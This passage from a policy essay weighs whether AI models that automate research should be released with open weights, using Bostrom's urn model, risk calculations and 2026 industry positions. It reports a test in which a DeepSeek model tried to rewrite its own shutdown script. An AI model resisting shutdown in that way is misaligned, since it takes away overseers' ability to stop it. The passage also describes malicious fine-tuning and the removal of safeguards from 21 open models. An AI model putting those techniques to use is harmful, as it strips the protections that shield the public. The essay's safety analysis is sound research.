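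Nielsen has since come to doubt the friendly view, which he calls the "incumbent position" because so many technologists hold it without arguing for it. It made sense when even medium-scale destruction was extremely difficult, but the last hundred years have made it much less safe to assume. William Leahy, the American admiral who was chief of staff during the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry and still predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. The price of energy doesn't rule out a cheap bomb, since Nielsen calculates that a one-kiloton explosion releases about as much energy as $50,000 worth of electricity. Nuclear weapons are expensive mainly because the material is difficult to make, and nobody has shown whether every possible weapon must share that difficulty.

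### What a clean record can show

Humanity has made a vast number of inventions without destroying itself, which looks like evidence against the vulnerable world hypothesis. Bostrom replies, "We have just been lucky." In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the Belgrade astronomer Ćirković objects that luck is notoriously difficult to prove.

A simple model shows how much safety can be inferred from a record of harmless inventions. Suppose every invention has the same unknown chance of being a black ball, and an observer initially considers every value of that chance equally likely. After *n* harmless inventions, the probability that the next *m* are also harmless is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After a million harmless inventions, humanity could be almost certain that the next one is safe, but the chance of at least one black ball in the next million would be about 50 per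 cent. If research models compressed the next million inventions into a decade, humanity would face that risk within the decade.

Someone who believes in the friendly world can fairly object that this starting point gives no weight to the possibility that there are no black balls. The table shows the results for an observer who starts by giving that possibility a probability of one half. In the last row, the observer spreads the other half evenly over a logarithmic scale, from one black ball per trillion inventions to every invention being a black ball.

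| Starting assumption | Chance that there are no black balls, after a million harmless inventions | Chance of at least one in the next million |
|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely | 0 | 50% |
| Even odds of none; otherwise all rates equally likely | 99.9999% | 1 in 2 million |
| Even odds of none; otherwise logarithmic | 68% | 1.7% |

The same history can therefore justify near-certainty or very little confidence, depending on what the observer believed beforehand. The logarithmic assumption seems the most reasonable for something that may be extremely rare, since nobody could distinguish a rate of one in a billion from a rate of zero after a million safe draws. On that assumption the record favours a friendly world, though a 1.7 per cent chance of devastation would still be alarming.

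The calculation also treats past inventions as a fair sample of future ones. However, people can examine the record only if humanity has survived, so the record will never include a human extinction, however dangerous past inventions were. This bias matters less for an event near Bostrom's threshold, because most people would survive and could record it.

A bigger difficulty is that most inventors were looking for something useful. Nielsen discusses the argument that if "Ice-9", a fictional form of ice that turns ordinary water into more of itself, were easy to make, it would have formed by chance long ago. He replies that even over billions of years, random processes have produced only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of water molecules, while an adversary who understood water could go straight to the dangerous ones. Governments have searched deliberately for weapons for decades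 without finding an easy black ball, which is somewhat reassuring. But a government has little reason to look for a weapon that its own citizens could make at home, whereas a member of the apocalyptic residual with a research model would be looking for one.

### A map before a restriction

Ćirković thinks Bostrom is wrong to treat invention as essentially random. He proposes a "tech tree", a map of which technologies depend on which others, so that people can identify the black balls in advance and choose not to develop them. He compares the task to repairing a car with tens of thousands of parts, which looks hopeless to a driver but is routine for a mechanic. The mechanic doesn't need to know every part, because he knows roughly what each group of parts does and which are likely to fail. With a good enough map, giving up dangerous technologies might look equally manageable.

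The map would draw on exploratory engineering, the study of which techniques known physics permits and future engineers could plausibly build. Researchers could combine this with patent analysis, expert surveys and computer models that rank technologies under uncertainty. Ćirković regards mapping as a prerequisite for tighter oversight or for curbing any threatening line of research. A defender of open release could argue further that restricting a general research model now would be premature, because without such a map nobody can say that the model leads towards a black ball. Ćirković does not argue for open release. He presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's, and a finished map might well identify research that governments should stop.

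One objection is that the space of possible technologies is too large to map. Ćirković replies with a list of brilliant people who wrongly declared things impossible. Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, and Orville Wright thought no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris. But these mistakes should also worry anyone drawing such a map, since they show how badly experts can misjudge what is possible. If the map missed one black ball, people relying on it would wrongly believe that the whole region around that ball was safe.

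An accurate map of easily used weapons would be dangerous in a different way. Nielsen recounts how the bomb designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee, in rough outline, what it would take to build a crude nuclear device that could knock down the World Trade Center. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked out a design. Building it would still have required plutonium, which is scarce, but the map would by definition cover weapons without such an obstacle. If open research models were already in circulation, people who had them would learn where to search from even a vague entry. Models that automate research would greatly help the mapmakers, which is a reason to give them access but not to give it to everyone.

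### Faster invention as a defence

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), the writer Maxwell Tabarrok accepts the hypothesis for the sake of argument but still defends political liberty and technological progress, arguing that progress supplies the protections. Vaccines, masks or stronger immune systems could turn an engineered virus from a black ball into a gray one. He assumes that a civilization with every possible technology would be safe, so the danger lies in discovering technologies in the wrong order. He also assumes that every black ball has at least one antidote of its own.

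Tabarrok argues that an antidote is more likely to arrive in time if many researchers draw from the urn at once, because it may come out in the same handful as the black ball. He is right that this helps, but the effect is small. If an urn of 100 balls contains one black ball and one antidote, and people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes out before the antidote 50 per cent of the time. Drawing ten at a time lowers this to 45 per cent, and drawing 50 at a time lowers it to 25 per cent. With ten black balls, each with its own antidote, and one draw at a time, the chance that every antidote comes out before its black ball is 1 in 1,024.

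Tabarrok's argument about speed is better, because civilization may survive for a while between discovering a danger and discovering its antidote. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and its antidote in 30, and that each year in between carries a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Civilization has a 36 per cent chance of surviving the 20-year gap. If research goes twice as fast, the discoveries arrive in years 5 and 15, so the gap shrinks to 10 years and the chance of surviving it rises to 60 per cent.

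A reader of the essay objected that discovering an antidote is not the same as deploying it. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while a defence may have to work everywhere all the time. This objection matters most when the antidote would have come first anyway. Suppose scientists would discover a vaccine in year 10 and the pathogen in year 25, and that making and distributing the vaccine takes ten years however fast research goes. Everyone is protected by year 20, five years before the pathogen is discovered. If research goes twice as fast, the vaccine arrives in year 5 and the pathogen halfway through year 12, but protection is not complete until year 15, which creates two and a half years of danger that would not otherwise have existed. Open research models could well have this effect, since they speed up discovery far more than they speed up factories.

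Tabarrok answers that a countermeasure counts as an antidote only if it is cheap enough. If a virus costs its maker $5 per infection, the antidote might be a vaccine at $1 a dose or a mask at 50 cents. This meets part of the objection, but the stricter definition makes it harder to believe that every black ball has an antidote. Tabarrok is almost certain that every one does, because he estimates that white balls outnumber black ones by at least 500 million to one. But having that many harmless inventions does not guarantee that any of them will stop a particular weapon. For "easy nukes" he suggests blast-resistant buildings, or vehicles that would let people live far apart. Rebuilding cities in either way would presumably take decades.

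His criticism of regulators is harder to answer. He says a ban on laser enrichment of uranium would restrict companies such as GE and Hitachi, which want it for power stations, much more than North Korea or Iran. An indiscriminate restriction also blocks antidotes as well as weapons, and withholding a general research model is about as indiscriminate as a restriction can be. Supporters of restriction can reduce this problem by giving vetted scientists access, but they would have to know in advance who will find the antidote.

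### Powerful states and the apocalyptic residual

Tabarrok also argues that a world government with near-total surveillance would itself be a catastrophic risk. Many of the deadliest events in history were states killing or starving their own citizens. A world state could prevent dangerous inventions only if it stayed in power, so it would have reason to crush dissent, block inventions that threatened its rulers, and search for destructive weapons to stay ahead of its subjects. Even a state able to reduce risk might not choose to. Governments already subsidize fossil fuels and farming in obviously harmful ways because small groups benefit.

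Ćirković suggests another way state power could backfire, which he calls the Ye Wenjie effect. Ye Wenjie is an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, so surveillance meant to catch these people could produce more of them. His main illustration is fictional, and he does not estimate how many people the effect creates. By Bostrom's logarithmic reasoning, doubling the residual would raise the risk by only 5 to 10 percentage points, so the effect would have to be large to matter much.

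Several readers complained that Tabarrok overstates what Bostrom recommends. They said Bostrom calls for mass surveillance only against certain kinds of black ball, such as a pathogen that could kill billions after a single malicious use, and that he gives this as a reason for surveillance that other reasons may outweigh. Tabarrok admitted to some sloppy wording but noted that his essay also mentions this qualification. He cited Bostrom's policy summary, which says that a general capacity to handle such inventions would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". But he mainly argued that even the narrow claim is wrong, because vaccines or protective equipment might also stop the pathogen. One critic replied that a Type-1 technology devastates civilization by default, so anyone who assumes one has already assumed that masks will not be enough.

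The critics are right about Bostrom's overall position, but his definition is less decisive about vaccines than they suppose, because he allows that an affordable defence can close a vulnerability after it has opened. Whether a defence would arrive in time is an empirical question. Another reader suggested that governments might need unusual powers only temporarily. Tabarrok replied that this would require a reliable way of taking the powers back, and neither Bostrom nor his defenders in that discussion supplied one.

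Tabarrok's argument counts against a rule that stops companies from publishing certain files only if enforcing the rule would eventually require the kind of state he describes. The rule itself is much milder than a world government, and its supporters could share all of his fears about tyranny.

### If only a few hold research automation

A milder restriction could still concentrate power. If developers keep their weights private, research automation remains with a few companies and the governments able to command them. That reduces the danger from millions of holders, which Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, but replaces it with a danger from a few powerful actors, which he calls a Type-2a vulnerability.

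Bostrom has a note on regimes that no longer need their populations. Rulers have usually depended on large numbers of people to fight, work, pay taxes and invent things. A government that could automate all of this would lose a practical reason to keep its citizens alive and reasonably content, and the citizens would lose most of their ability to resist. Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of the world's population is fewer people than live in either China or India, so one such government could reach it without attacking anyone abroad. Wide access to research automation might let citizens and smaller countries keep some power of their own.

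The argument is serious, but publishing weights would spread power less than it seems. A government with a million chips can run far more copies of an open model than its citizens can, and it gets the weights on the same day they do. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) says his primary concern is authoritarian governments having the most powerful AI. He fears they would use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people, and he thinks this danger is the same whether or not their models have open weights.

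Equal access may not prevent a war either. If an open model helped every state discover how to track submarines, as in Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, they would all be equally able to launch a surprise attack and equally afraid of one. If only one state had the discovery, the result might be domination instead of war, which is also bad.

Developers and governments could also spread the benefits without publishing the weights. Several competing developers could serve many customers, and governments could guarantee access for universities and smaller countries. Those users would still depend on companies that could cut them off, which is the strongest reason to want their own copy of the weights. The danger of concentrated power is therefore a strong argument against letting a few organizations keep research automation to themselves, but a weaker one for letting anyone download it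 anonymously.

### The industry letter of July 2026

The companies that defended open weights in the summer of 2026 also warned about concentration, though they were more concerned about markets than tyranny. On July 24, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 (Fortune, 2026), American technology companies issued an open letter, which appears in full in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 initial signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. Google and OpenAI joined that weekend even though they sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), while Anthropic did not sign. By August 3, more than 270 companies and organizations had signed.

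The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying the highest prices for every task. They also argue that competition keeps the gains from AI widely shared, and that customers who hold the weights cannot be locked into one supplier. On security, they argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that many independent researchers will find flaws that a single company would miss. They add that closed models can leak or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure".

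They also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can easily trace or reverse modified copies. They propose avoiding "premature restrictions" and tying protections to "real and demonstrated harms". They do not mention biological weapons, propose required tests before release, or discuss what might follow if a model could discover new weapons. Their main example of defence is cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw can often repair it with the same tools.

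Amodei disputes that example in the post Anthropic published three days later. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. A sufficiently capable model might quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, whereas defending against it would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce Covid-19 vaccines. He still calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denies that Anthropic has ever sought to ban open weights as a category.

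Both sides have money at stake. Many signatories sell chips, computing services or products built on open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. This risk is a good reason to demand evidence before restricting anyone. With a Type-1 technology, however, the first demonstrated harm could be the catastrophe. The signatories' standard would work only if "demonstrated" included dangerous results in a laboratory test, and their letter is unclear on this.

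### Resilience in a world of capable models

Defenders of openness can avoid much of this dispute by assuming that capable models will spread whatever governments do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They think AI is transformative and its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but that human institutions will set the pace of its effects. They want a broad portfolio of defences and argue that societal resilience must become central to it, because they consider it the most neglected part. In the essay, they also announce STABL, a research organization that will study defences beyond aligning models and preventing their spread.

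Their position offers some reassurance about sudden danger. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that gains in AI capability affect society through a long causal chain. Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. If that gap persists, models may keep solving difficult, clearly specified problems but struggle with a long, messy search for an unknown weapon.

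But a Type-1 technology is dangerous because few steps separate discovery from harm. An attacker can use it without a regulator's approval, a large organization or willing customers, all of which defenders usually need. Kapoor and colleagues point out that clinical trials take years, so AI that speeds up drug discovery may not produce a medicine much sooner. They expect slow institutions to moderate AI's effects, but in this case the slowness would delay a vaccine more than an attack.

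Resilience would therefore have to exist before anyone made the discovery. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) argues for building layered biological defences now, before AI-enabled weapons become undeniably advanced. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to societal resilience, so the field may not stay neglected for long. People who plan for resilience do not necessarily oppose controls. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers detecting, responding to and recovering from biological threats, but it also devotes a chapter to prevention, including the governance of biological AI tools and the screening of DNA orders.

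General defences have a great advantage over restrictions because they can work against threats nobody has identified. Good masks and clean indoor air would reduce the spread of many airborne pathogens, including ones not yet designed, whether they came from an open model, a stolen one or a government laboratory. However, they would not protect anyone from a cheap nuclear bomb. Kapoor and colleagues thus give a strong reason to build defences whatever the policy on releasing model weights. Their argument supports publishing a dangerous model only if those defences are already in place, or if withholding the model would not keep its abilities from dangerous people.

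## The case for releasing only after tests or a delay

Some people want to decide case by case whether a model's weights should be published, judging each model by what it could do in the hands of someone who removes its safeguards, retrains it to do harm and gives it whatever tools might help. In their view, the developer should publish the weights if the model adds little to what such a person could already do. If it adds a lot, the developer should wait, share copies only with people it has checked, or keep the weights to itself.

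The tests have to come before release because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, which criticises the Chinese developer DeepSeek over its v3.2 model, gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. People found out only after its release that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and eventually withdrawing it did not stop copies from circulating. According to the article, v3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. But some later model will be, possibly soon, and developers will not know which one unless they test them.

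### Protection first

Conditional release is one way to practise differential technological development, which aims to produce protective technologies before dangerous ones. A general research model would speed up work on both weapons and defences, but its developer can decide who gets it first.

To see how much a head start might help defenders, suppose a defence against some class of weapons needs six more years of research, and a new model lets defenders work twice as fast. Suppose also that each year between the model's open release and the completion of the defence carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe.

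| Release policy | Defence ready after | Years of danger | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 3 years | 3 | 5.9% |
| Nobody gets the model for a year, then publish | 3.5 years | 2.5 | 4.9% |
| Defenders get it now, everyone else in a year | 3 years | 2 | 4.0% |

The year's delay does about twice as much good if defenders have the model during that year. Early access helps them less if most of the six years is spent on clinical trials and building factories, which a model can't speed up as easily.

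People disagree about how much defenders need a head start. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model-sharing company Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organization SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. If Papadatos is right, giving attackers and defenders the same model on the same day favours the attackers.

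### Proposals for testing and tiers

In Anthropic's statement of July 27, 2026, Amodei calls for mandatory tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. He welcomes industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He rejects a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models, arguing that people planning an attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

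Amodei thinks tests should settle whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. He says testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because that is in its interest too.

He does not set a pass mark or say what should happen to a model that fails. The same test result can also mean different things for open and closed models, because only a hosted model is sure to keep its filters and monitoring. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk, but The Next Web reports that so far it does not cover open ones.

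In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose what should happen after a model is tested. They would keep most models open to everyone. If a model crossed a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer could let credentialed researchers download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them its weights. A developer that could not release a model safely would not release it. Özcan and colleagues accept that this approach may eventually leave most of the world without access to some models.

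Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons, because companies now judge similar models inconsistently. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That July, DeepSeek's R1, which was open to anyone, outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues concede that these benchmarks do not match Anthropic's undisclosed risk tests. The comparison is therefore good evidence that companies follow different rules, though it does little to show that R1 was dangerous.

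Letting researchers download the weights is the riskiest part of the scheme, since one leak would turn a restricted release into an open one. If 5,000 researchers had copies and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking theirs in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 39 per cent. A sandbox avoids this problem, although researchers can do less with a model whose internals they cannot examine.

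### OpenAI's worst-case test

In 2025, while preparing to release gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous a skilled attacker with the weights could make such a model. It had postponed the release that July, citing safety. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The researchers took the attacker's role and retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

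The researchers chose two domains, biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats, gave the model a web browser, and trained it on the tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. They then compared the retrained model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open-weight models from other developers.

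The retrained gpt-oss performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged below its "High" capability level in both domains. It may have been marginally more capable in biology than other open models, but it did not substantially advance what open models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights that August.

The argument from o3 is that if a stronger model is not dangerous enough to withhold, neither is a weaker one. This holds only if OpenAI judged o3 correctly and nobody later finds a better way to retrain gpt-oss. Few attackers in 2025 could have matched OpenAI's expertise and computing power, so the test was probably a fair estimate of the worst case at the time. But copies of gpt-oss will still be around when attackers have better methods.

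The verdict on gpt-oss is now mostly of historical interest, since current models are far more capable than gpt-oss or o3. Other developers have since taken up testing models without their protections. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, to evaluate one of its models, and Concordia published the results in November 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's filters and in 12 per cent with them. The lower figure is a poor guide to how a downloaded copy behaves, because the provider's filters don't come with the download.

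Alibaba and Tencent have announced that they will reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek had a poor reputation for safety when it set out its own rules for release. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to three companies, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral. On December 3, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. 观察者网 reported that the document had disappeared from the company's website by the next day, though users had saved copies. It is therefore unclear whether the policy still stands as written.

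In the summary, DeepSeek reaffirms its commitment to open weights but requires separate approval for hosting a model and for publishing it. It assesses each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Its evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk to an acceptable level. They then compare the model with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed ones, and assign it a level in each area. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of the levels.

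| Level | The model's standing in a risk area | Requirements for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, safeguards (preferably ones that still work after release), consideration of a staged release, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
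| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, with an internal record of it, and committee approval |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. The company takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which defines them by where a model operates, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. The safety margin is the distance between a red line and the risk that remains after all precautions.

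DeepSeek will test every model it plans to publish without the filters that protect its hosted service. This is a sensible requirement, but as ChinaTechNews describes it, the test is milder than OpenAI's, which also involved retraining the model to cause harm.

Because DeepSeek compares each model with its rivals, its next model can drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer if a careless competitor publishes something stronger. This is partly reasonable, since withholding a model achieves little when people can already download a better one. But small increases in capability can add up. If each of ten releases is 5 per cent more capable than the one before, the last is 63 per cent more capable than the model the series started from. DeepSeek partly allows for this by recording a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one.

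The closed models used for comparison keep improving. Open models trail them by only a few months, so a model that would be L3 in January could be L2 by June simply because DeepSeek waited. The red lines do not fully solve this, because DeepSeek requires red-line analysis only at L2 and L3, and a model that drops to L1 after a rival's release can skip it. DeepSeek says it will not release any model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable, which could stop a dangerous model at any level. But it relies on expert judgement, without fixed numerical limits, and does not promise to publish its safety-margin analyses.

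DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep to rules they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Outsiders could not easily check whether DeepSeek had kept to its rules, since the safety margin might be recorded only in an internal file.

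### Safeguards after release

Releasing a model would be much easier to defend if its safeguards still worked afterward. In August 2026, researchers at the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, reported that they could defeat the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested. A developer should therefore decide whether to release a model as if it had no safeguards. The finding does not mean that all 21 models were dangerous, because removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge or skill it never had.

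In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper and colleagues (2025) list 16 unsolved problems in training data, training methods, evaluation, deployment and post-release monitoring. They value open weights for making independent research possible and want developers to be more open about their methods and evaluations.

Researchers are working on more durable protections. Özcan and colleagues describe two methods that they consider early-stage. One adds defensive layers designed to resist removal, and the other encrypts a model's parameters so that only people with a key can modify it. Amodei mentions another possibility, training models in modules, which Anthropic and AE Studio have researched.

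Even a lasting safeguard might not work well on a model that automates research. A developer can remove what a model knows about a particular pathogen, but a model that is good at research may be able to recover it from published papers. A developer also cannot remove knowledge of a technology that nobody has invented.

### Testing for an unknown technology

All the tests so far concern dangers someone can name. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies of 12 developers, finds that they set thresholds for specific capabilities that would pose severe risks. OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability, which it applied to gpt-oss, concerns whether a model would help novices create known threats. Its higher threshold, "Critical", does cover discovery, since it includes helping an expert develop a dangerous new threat. But an examiner still has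 to decide in advance to look at biology, and the next black ball could come from chemistry or materials science.

Testers could instead ask the model to search for a catastrophic technology. If *n* independent searches all fail, they can be 95 per cent confident that a single search has less than about a 3/*n* chance of success. After 1,000 failed searches, the limit is 0.3 per cent, which would still allow an average of up to 3,000 successes if holders of the model ran a million searches. Testers would need to see about three million searches fail to be confident that a million more would produce fewer than one success on average.

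People put similar questions to the same model, so real searches are not independent, and 1,000 well-chosen ones might cover much of what holders would try. Even so, holders would far outnumber testers. Testers might also fail to recognise a dangerous result, and if they found a black ball, they would have created the knowledge they were trying to prevent.

It would be safer to test general research ability. Examiners could give a model problems that scientists solved after its training data ends, then measure how often it found the answer, at what cost and with how much laboratory work. A low score would be a fairly good reason to release the model, since a system that struggles to rediscover ordinary findings is unlikely to make an extraordinary one. A high score would be harder to interpret, because a model that was excellent for vaccine research would get one too. It would show that people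 with the model could search effectively, but not whether there was anything catastrophic to find or whether someone would find a defence first.

DeepSeek's policy covers a small part of this. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, reports that the policy's definition of loss of control includes a model creating or improving AI systems by itself. That is one kind of research ability, but a model could be poor at AI research and good at chemistry.

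The evidence about a capable research model will probably remain inconclusive, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues would open a model only when there is credible evidence that people can effectively mitigate its risks. Nobody can produce such evidence for unknown technologies, which are the most important case here, so their rule, applied strictly, could keep the best research models private indefinitely. That is close to a policy of restriction. DeepSeek's version of the middle position is close to open release, because it requires a safety margin only for the red lines DeepSeek has drawn. A model that stayed clear of all of them could be released even if it was very good at finding things nobody had thought of.

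### What a delay can buy

A staged release partly solves this problem, because developers can learn from the waiting period. Suppose a company hosts a model for six months before publishing it, and its customers complete 200,000 research projects without an alarming discovery. By the same formula as before, the chance that a similar project would produce one is probably below 1.5 in 100,000. No laboratory could run that many tests. But customers would know that the company could monitor them, so a member of the apocalyptic residual would have a strong reason to wait until the model could be downloaded. The trial would therefore provide better evidence about accidental discoveries than about deliberate ones.

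Delay can also help even if nobody learns anything during it, because defenders have more time to prepare general defences such as masks and clean indoor air. This is the best reply to the objection that tests cannot detect unknown dangers, but it applies only to threats that those defences can reduce.

Developers have recently accepted some delays for safety. 刘 reports that OpenAI paused the training of an internal model to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. These delays affected training, not the publication of weights, but they show that leading companies will sometimes wait a month or two.

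A delay of a month or two is short compared with the years that Amodei expects biological defences to take. In the earlier example, publishing at once meant three years of danger. Delaying the open release by two months, while defenders already had the model, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 5.9 to 5.6 per cent. If the real risk were anything like that high, even this reduction would save many lives in expectation. To get most of the benefit, however, a developer would have to wait until a particular defence was ready, such as enough protective masks for essential workers, and be willing to withhold the weights for years if that defence was late.

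## How likely automated research is to find an easily used catastrophic technology

Withholding a research-automating model for years makes sense only if there is a real chance that people with access to it would find an easily used catastrophic technology. Nobody has measured that chance, but a simple calculation shows what it depends on, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 helps estimate some of the inputs.

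### The urn calculation

Suppose each research project is one draw from the urn of inventions, with the same independent chance, *p*, of producing a black ball. The chance that *N* projects produce at least one is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a million, 10,000 projects a year give a chance of about 1 per cent a year. If AI raises the number of projects to a million a year, the chance rises to about 63 per cent.

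These inputs are invented, and different ones give very different answers. If each project has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a black ball, a million projects a year carry a 0.1 per cent risk. If the chance is one in 10,000, the original 10,000 projects already carry a 63 per cent risk. The calculation is still useful for showing how risk grows with the amount of research. As long as black balls are rare, ten times as much research brings nearly ten times the risk, even though any single project remains very unlikely to do harm.

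For ordinary research, a one-in-a-million chance of finding a black ball per project is too high an estimate. Scientists publish about three million papers a year, and if each paper represented one project, they would find at least one black ball in 95 per cent of years. They have found none so far. But almost none of those scientists were looking for a weapon, so nobody can infer from their record how often deliberate searches by someone with the model would succeed.

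### Bostrom's amended urn

Bostrom admits that the urn is a crude picture and suggests several ways to make it more realistic. Each of them changes the calculation.

A ball's texture can hint at its colour, just as researchers can sometimes tell in advance that a line of work is dangerous. Careful researchers can use such hints to avoid dangerous work, but malicious ones could use them to find it. Suppose that one ball in a million is black and that all the black balls are among the roughest 1 per cent. Someone who draws only from that 1 per cent has a one in 10,000 chance of drawing a black ball each time, so 10,000 deliberate searches are as dangerous as a million ordinary projects. A researcher who avoids those balls runs no risk. What people use the models to look for may therefore matter more than how many projects they run.

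Redirecting an automated search toward harm can be easy. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), describes a drug-discovery model that researchers redirected to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours they had tens of thousands of candidates, some of them new. A list of candidates is still a long way from a weapon, because someone has to make and test the molecules, and even further from one that could devastate civilization.

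Bostrom also imagines strings or elastic bands between some of the balls, so that pulling out one drags out others. Drawing a harmless ball could therefore bring out a black one. Strings between black balls would also make them arrive in clusters. If black balls come out singly, at an average of one a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is 63 per cent. If they come out in bunches of five at the same average rate, a bunch arrives only about once every five years, and the chance falls to 18 per cent. More years would pass without a black ball, but each bunch would bring five dangers at once.

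The urn is also "highly tubular", because some inventions have to come before others. Bostrom doubts that any society will be found using both jet planes and flint axes. Researchers can't reach a black ball deep in the urn until they have drawn the balls above it, so the risk per project may be zero for years and then rise suddenly. If 100,000 projects lie between present knowledge and a black ball, researchers would reach it in ten years at 10,000 projects a year, or in about five weeks at a million a year. The five-week figure assumes that AI can speed up every project, which is unlikely if some of them need new machines or materials.

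Finally, Bostrom replaces the single hand drawing inventions from the urn with "a throng of scuffling prospectors" who hope for gold, glory and citations. Most of them want to find something useful, but nobody controls them all, and openly released research models would add many more.

### Repeated searches, defences and an urn without black balls

Searches by a million holders of the same model would overlap heavily. Suppose the model can produce 100,000 distinct ideas and each search tries one at random. On average, *N* searches would cover 100,000 × (1 − e^(−*N*/100,000)) different ideas. Ten thousand searches would cover about 9,500, so few would be repeats. A million would cover almost all 100,000, and the chance of finding a black ball would be 9.5 per cent, instead of 63 per cent if every search tried a different idea. Beyond a million, extra holders would add almost nothing unless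 they retrained the model or combined it with other tools.

A discovery is also harder to keep secret when several people make it. In this example, each idea occurs to about ten people. If one of the ideas is a black ball, and each of the ten has a 20 per cent chance of publishing it, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of them will.

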